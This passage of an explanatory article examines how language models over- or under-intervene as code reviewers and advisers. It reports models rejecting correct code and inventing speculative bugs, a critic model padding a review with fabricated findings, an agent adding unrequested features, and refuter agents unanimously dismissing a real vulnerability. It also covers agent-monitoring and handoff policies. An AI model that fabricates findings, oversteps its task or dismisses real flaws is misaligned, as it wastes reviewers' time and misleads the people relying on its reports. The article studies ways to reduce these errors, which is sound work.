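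In one example from 404 Media, someone hates a job that helps many people and has to decide whether to quit. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

A general tendency to say "no" could make a model passive in a dilemma and overactive as a code reviewer. If someone asks "Should I step in?", "no" recommends inaction, but if a developer asks "Does this code meet the requirement?", "no" is the intervention. Cheung and colleagues found such a tendency in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The gap between yes and no across opposite wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. When the researchers reworded the dilemmas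 to check for both biases, the models still preferred inaction as well as "no".

Their last study looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. So at least in this family of models, training a model as an assistant made it more likely to recommend doing nothing. This is evidence against the idea that such training creates a general tendency to act. It is weaker evidence against a tendency to write, because a model that advises someone to do nothing still produces a complete answer.

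The preference for inaction isn't universal. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports a test that asked two models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. OpenAI's o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, it avoided a clear answer.

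In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone altered models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments didn't hold up. Any measured preference for inaction could therefore also depend partly on the format of the question, though their paper doesn't address Cheung and colleagues' paper, which came out two months later.

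The dilemmas also differ from reviewing in ways that could matter. The models were giving advice or standing in for a person, and many of the actions were serious and hard to reverse. Still, the results agree with the humidifier test described earlier, in which most models were too reluctant to use a tool. Models that hold back in these settings but intervene too much as reviewers must be responding to something about the review, whether the role, the question or the form of the answer.

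### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out which, a researcher could have a model judge the same functions while varying three parts of the prompt independently:

1. The role: the prompt either begins with "You are a code reviewer" or doesn't.
2. The base rate: the prompt either gives no rate or includes "About one in ten of the functions you see is faulty."
3. The permission to do nothing: the prompt either omits it or includes "A review with no comments is a complete review."

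This makes eight prompts. The model would judge a correct and a faulty version of every function under each prompt, in separate conversations. In further conversations, the researcher would show it the same prompts and functions but ask only how likely a fault was. The results should differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Effect of adding the role | What should reduce needless reports |
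|---|---|---|
| Inference about the case | More reports, and higher estimates of the chance of a fault | The base rate, mainly when there is a role |
| Inference about the request | More reports, with the same estimates | The permission, mainly when there is a role |
| Training that rewards visible output | Little | Making approval take as much writing as a report |
| Inability | Little | Better analysis of the code |
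| Output form | Little | Different labels or fields |
| Belief that misses cost more | More reports only if the role suggests high stakes | A stated cost for false alarms |
| Guess that it's a test | Little | The base rate, equally with and without a role |

GPT-4o's verdict-only results suggest how large the differences could be. If it rejected so much code because it believed that 85% of the functions were faulty, telling it that only 10% were should move its criterion from −0.7 to about +0.8. Its false alarms would drop from 26% to about 2%, and its misses would rise from 2% to about 32%. If it instead assumed that half were faulty and rejected code because an empty review seemed like a failure, telling it this would move the criterion only to about +0.2, with false alarms of about 7% and misses of about 13%. A few hundred functions would be enough to tell these outcomes apart.

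Those figures assume that the model uses the stated rate perfectly, but Laubrock found that most assistants overreact to a stated rate. The researcher could use the prompts without a role to measure how strongly the same model responds to the rate, then subtract that response before judging what the role contributed.

A code experiment could follow Huang's design in handling the answer format. Half the prompts would ask whether the code meets the requirement and half whether it contains a fault, with neutral labels in both orders. Huang based his margins of error on the number of dilemmas, not the number of calls, because asking about the same dilemma again reveals little about how a model handles others. The experiment would likewise gain more from adding functions than from repeating runs. It should use bugs that models or developers actually made.

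A prompt without a role would still have to ask a question about the code, and that question might itself suggest that something is wrong, so the experiment could measure only what the role adds. Testing a role that doesn't involve finding faults, such as "You are a software engineer", would show whether any job title has the same effect. If removing the reviewer's role didn't change the criterion, the hypothesis that the role causes over-intervention would be wrong for that model and task, even if the model still rejected a lot of correct code.

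## What reduces needless intervention when wording is not enough?

A developer can limit needless interventions, even without knowing what causes them, by checking each one before anyone acts on it. Restraint clauses and reasoning before the verdict reduced false alarms in some tests, but many remained. Checks that add new evidence, such as running the code, have worked better than asking another model for its opinion.

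### When faults are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose 50 of a team's 1,000 code changes are faulty, and its reviewer has the error rates that Jin and Chen measured for GPT-4o on HumanEval with the verdict-only prompt. The reviewer would catch 97.6% of the faulty changes and reject 26.2% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty changes (50) | Sound changes (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects (298) | 49 | 249 |
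| Reviewer approves (702) | 1 | 701 |

Only about one rejection in six is correct. In Jin and Chen's test, 79% of rejections were correct at the same error rates, because half the functions were buggy. Catching the one remaining fault would barely help the team, since only 50 of 299 rejections would then be correct. For half the rejections to be correct, the reviewer could reject only about 5% of the sound changes.

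Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five developers and code reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who needed about ten minutes to check each alarm from an automated bug finder. At that pace, checking the 249 false alarms would take more than 41 hours.

### Two bug bounties that stopped

Open-source projects have faced a similar problem with reports from outsiders. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over networks, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on January 31, 2026. He called the decision an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". He also told the Swedish news site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*,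 that "AI slop and bad reports in general" had been increasing. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), curl could confirm fewer than 5% of reports.

The bounty was also a cause. The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said it gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". A submitter who might earn a reward and loses nothing by being wrong has a reason to report almost anything. It is unclear how many of the false reports came from models that flag flaws too readily and how many from people who didn't care whether the flaws existed. But according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

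HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, gave a different reason when it paused new submissions in March 2026 to its Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in open-source software. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, it cited AI-assisted research finding flaws faster and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. HackerOne was complaining about volume rather than false reports, so a better filter for false alarms wouldn't resolve the problem. The pause also cut off funding for other bounties, including the one Node.js had offered since 2016, as the project explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

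### Running the fix that the model proposes

Under Jin and Chen's fullest prompt, a model that rejects a function also supplies a corrected version. Their filter then runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

| Original function | Model's correction | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Approves the original, because the correction was unnecessary |
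| Passes | Fails | Approves the original, because the correction made it worse |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Drops the extra tests, which may demand too much, and asks the model again up to twice. If that settles nothing, it keeps the rejection |

The next table compares the filter with the verdict-only prompt on HumanEval, with false alarms before the slash and misses after it.

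| Model | Verdict only | Fullest prompt | Fullest prompt with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 70.7% / 0% | 23.2% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 25.0% / 7.8% | 5.8% / 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 46.0% / 1.9% | 8.7% / 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 82.3% / 4.9% | 27.4% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small | 35.9% / 6.7% | 50.0% / 3.7% | 16.5% / 5.5% |

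For GPT-4o, the filter did little more than offset the increase in false rejections caused by asking for an explanation and a fix. On MBPP, GPT-4o still rejected 40% of the correct functions after filtering, compared with 36% under the verdict-only prompt. The other four models fell well below their verdict-only rates on both benchmarks. With Claude's filtered rates, the team in the example would get about 83 false alarms instead of 249 and miss roughly the same number of faults.

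These results depend on having good tests. The correct functions in HumanEval pass the benchmark's tests by design, so running those tests without a reviewer should have cleared all of them. The remaining false alarms presumably come from extra tests that are stricter than the requirement, or from corrections that change how the function handles unusual inputs. A reviewer is most useful for code that the existing tests don't cover, but for that code the filter has only the tests that GPT-4o writes. On QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow, four of the five models each let one more faulty function through after filtering.

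Like Ali's evidence gate, the filter uses a program to decide whether the model's objection counts. The filter is less strict, because a rejection can stand when both versions fail.

### Asking whether stepping in would help

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied systems that monitor an agent and can let it continue, hand its task to a stronger model, or give up. These systems usually estimate the agent's chance of failing and step in when it exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues object that two tasks can be equally likely to fail even though stepping in would help only one of them.

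Suppose two agents are each looking for a mug in a simulated kitchen, and each has an 80% chance of failing. One keeps opening the wrong cupboards, and a stronger model would soon find the mug. The other has broken the mug, so nobody can complete the task. A system that looks only at the 80% must treat them alike. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the expected result of each option. The benefit of an intervention is

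expected score if the system intervenes − expected score if the agent continues.

In the main test, success scores 1, failure −1 and giving up 0. A handoff to the stronger model subtracts 0.05, and every step subtracts 0.01. If the stronger model would need 20 more steps, a handoff scores better on average than giving up only if that model's chance of success is above 62.5%.

To learn these values, the researchers need to know what would have happened under each option:

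1. They record an agent attempting a task and choose a point partway through.
2. They replay the attempt to exactly that point.
3. From there, they run each option separately and record the scores.
4. They train a small statistical model to predict the scores from what had happened up to that point.

In use, the system makes its predictions and chooses one option without trying the others. The researchers tested it on 300 new tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agents ran on two small models, and GPT-5.4 took over after a handoff.

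| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Step in when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose the option with the best expected result | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

In a separate comparison with an ideal expert as the helper, Zhang and colleagues changed only what the statistical model learned to predict. Its choices scored an average of 0.51 below the best available option when it predicted failure, and 0.09 below when it predicted the result of intervening.

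Making the risk estimates more accurate did not produce this improvement. When the researchers rescaled an agent's confidence scores, the average gap between those scores and the actual success rates fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on them got no better. Rescaling leaves the tasks in the same order of risk, and among those with a predicted risk above 70%, handing over was best for 46% and giving up was best for 48%. Similarly, stating the base rate in a prompt can make a reviewer less suspicious of every function, but it doesn't help the reviewer tell which comments would be useful.

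By this standard, an intervention can be needless even when the problem is real. In INT-BENCH, only about a quarter of the teachers' interventions during the student's work turned a wrong answer into a right one. If we measure only false alarms, an unsuccessful hint to a failing student counts as a correct intervention.

The approach also avoids the question of how a model interprets its role, because the statistical model receives no job title or instructions. Recorded results and stated costs determine how readily it acts.

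In the main test, it scored only 0.03 higher than a system that gave up on every task immediately would have, because a failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from giving up at better times. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer, the improvement was small, and on one set it may have been due to chance.

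Collecting the training data took about twice the resources of letting the agent continue, although in another test a quarter of the extra runs gave 92% of the benefit. The method also requires situations that researchers can replay exactly, such as a simulated kitchen, so it can't be used on an argument between forum members.

### A reviewer and a critic

Having a second model check the review is simpler because it requires no tests or replays. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a code change and another copy, the critic, assess the review. The two exchanged messages until they agreed or had completed five rounds, and neither could edit the code.

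Qiu and Gill tested this on 100 real changes from GitHub. A judge model, GPT-5.2, matched the models' comments to the human reviewers' comments. The F1 score combines the share of the models' comments that matched with the share of the human comments that the models found. A single reviewer scored 0.495 and two independent reviewers scored 0.503, but the reviewer with a critic scored 0.457.

Two cases show what went wrong. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug, and the judge classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the code, but the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left the bug out.

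The first case fits the pragmatic hypothesis, because the critic had its own role and adding a finding is an obvious way to perform it. The second case doesn't fit, because the critic abandoned an intervention it should have kept. Qiu and Gill attribute both failures to pressure to agree, which can produce false alarms or misses depending on which side yields.

They then revised the prompts and kept the two roles. The critic now had to choose between three responses:

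- agree with the review, in which case the reviewer keeps every finding;
- disagree and cite code that contradicts a finding, in which case the reviewer revises it;
- raise a concern without such code, in which case the reviewer must cite code that confirms the finding or drop it.

The F1 score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. This fix also changed the wording, but it added a requirement for evidence, while restraint clauses are usually instructions to intervene less. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same 100 changes. The rules also can't remove anything unless the critic objects, so a critic that agrees too readily would leave every false alarm in place. Because F1 reflects both false alarms and missed problems, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer needless comments.

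The loop also uses more tokens, the units of text that models process. On 500 real software issues, an agent with a reviewer and critic used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone, and solved 75.2% of the issues instead of 71.6%.

The loop also sometimes created work. One issue asked for a new option in a program that writes tables. Working alone, the agent solved it with a 24-line change. With the loop, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user tried to read such a table, and the critic didn't object that nobody had asked for this. The agent added code for reading tables, and its change failed the tests. This is the "added requirement" error from Jin and Chen's list, but here an agent acted on it.

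### Agents told to reject findings

Agarwal gave some agents the opposite job, which was to refute reported flaws. If models treat a role as a call to exercise it, refuters should reject too much, just as reviewers do, but their excess would appear as misses instead of false alarms. The procedure has several stages:

1. Agents search different parts of a program for security flaws, and each must explain why its finding might not be exploitable.
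2. One agent argues that a finding is real while two others try to refute it. The refuters see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't sway them.
3. The survivors face a larger contest, with two agents arguing for each finding and three against it.
4. An agent tests what remains by running the software.
5. A model from a different developer criticizes the findings that are left.

In a 31-day campaign covering seven targets, the process rejected about 135 of some 171 candidate flaws, or 79%. In the two parts that used the finished procedure most consistently, it rejected 25 of 30, or 83%. The work led to four entries in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities, three public and one still under embargo, along with other accepted corrections. The campaign cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's labor.

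Agarwal didn't measure how many real flaws the process threw out, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right. If one in twenty of the 135 rejected candidates was a real flaw, the process wrongly rejected about seven.

The agents initially rejected at least one real flaw. One agent had found that a number could grow too large for its storage in lcms2, a library that manages colors in images. The agents unanimously gave the finding the verdict "DO NOT FILE" because triggering the flaw seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker would struggle to deliver. Agarwal overrode them and gave another agent the different task of trying other values for the dimensions used in the calculation. That agent found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes, about 36,000 times smaller, and the flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-41254.

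The case shows that a process built on refutation can reject a real finding, but not that the refuting role caused the error. The agents may have failed to think of a smaller file, and agents with a neutral role might have failed too. The agent that rescued the finding had both a different role and a more specific task, so either could explain its success. To isolate the role, a researcher would give the same real and false findings to agents told to refute them and to agents told only to judge them, then compare how often each group rejected real findings and accepted false ones. Agarwal's agents also lowered the estimated severity of flaws in eight of nine measured cases. He interprets this as correcting exaggeration, but agents that took their role as a reason to play down flaws would have done the same.

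Refuters can still confirm a false claim, however. In an early search of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, agents reported a flaw that would let an attacker learn about an encrypted message by watching how the software responded to altered copies. All ten agents assigned to check the claim confirmed it. Another agent then compiled the software and ran three test cases. The responses the attacker would have needed to tell apart were identical, so the flaw didn't exist. Agarwal made testing a required stage after this failure.

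### Filtering alarms with facts about the code

Du and colleagues asked four models to decide which alarms from Tencent's static analyzer were real. A static analyzer looks for bugs without running the code and reports anything that might go wrong. People had already checked all 433 alarms in the study and found that 328 were false, so the researchers could count both kinds of error.

With a basic prompt, the models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and dismissed 16% to 38% of the real bugs. LLM4PFA, a method Du had helped develop earlier, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. It extracts the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, then has the model check whether they can all be true at once. Suppose the analyzer warns that `total / count` might divide by zero, but an earlier line stops the function whenever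 `count` is zero. The alarm is false because the program reaches the division only when `count` is not zero.

The results for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, show how much the method matters. The last column gives the sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs dismissed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26% | 17% | 0.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25% | 6% | 0.9 |
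| Examples of real and false alarms | 72% | 26% | 1.2 |
| Much more of the surrounding code (LLM4SA) | 89% | 28% | 1.8 |
| Conditions from static analysis (LLM4PFA) | 94% | 12% | 2.7 |

LLM4PFA removed far more false alarms than the basic prompt and dismissed fewer real bugs, so the model wasn't simply dismissing more alarms of every kind. Agarwal's refuters were told to reject but had no comparable list of conditions to check, which may be why they could agree on a wrong answer in either direction.

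An older program in the study, LineVul, made the opposite error. This classifier, trained mostly on harmless code, dismissed all 433 alarms. It was right 76% of the time but found no bugs.

LLM4PFA took 13 to 58 seconds on average to check an alarm and cost at most 12 cents, while a person takes 10 to 20 minutes. Du and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the analyzer's alarms are false once they include cases they had to leave out of the data. At 90%, 1,000 alarms would include 100 real bugs and 900 false alarms. Claude with LLM4PFA would pass on about 88 of the real bugs and 54 of the false alarms, so most of the alarms developers saw would be real.

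It would also discard 12 real bugs, and Tencent expects its checks to catch at least 90% of real bugs. Du and colleagues therefore suggest that the method could replace one of the company's two rounds of human review, while people still do the other.
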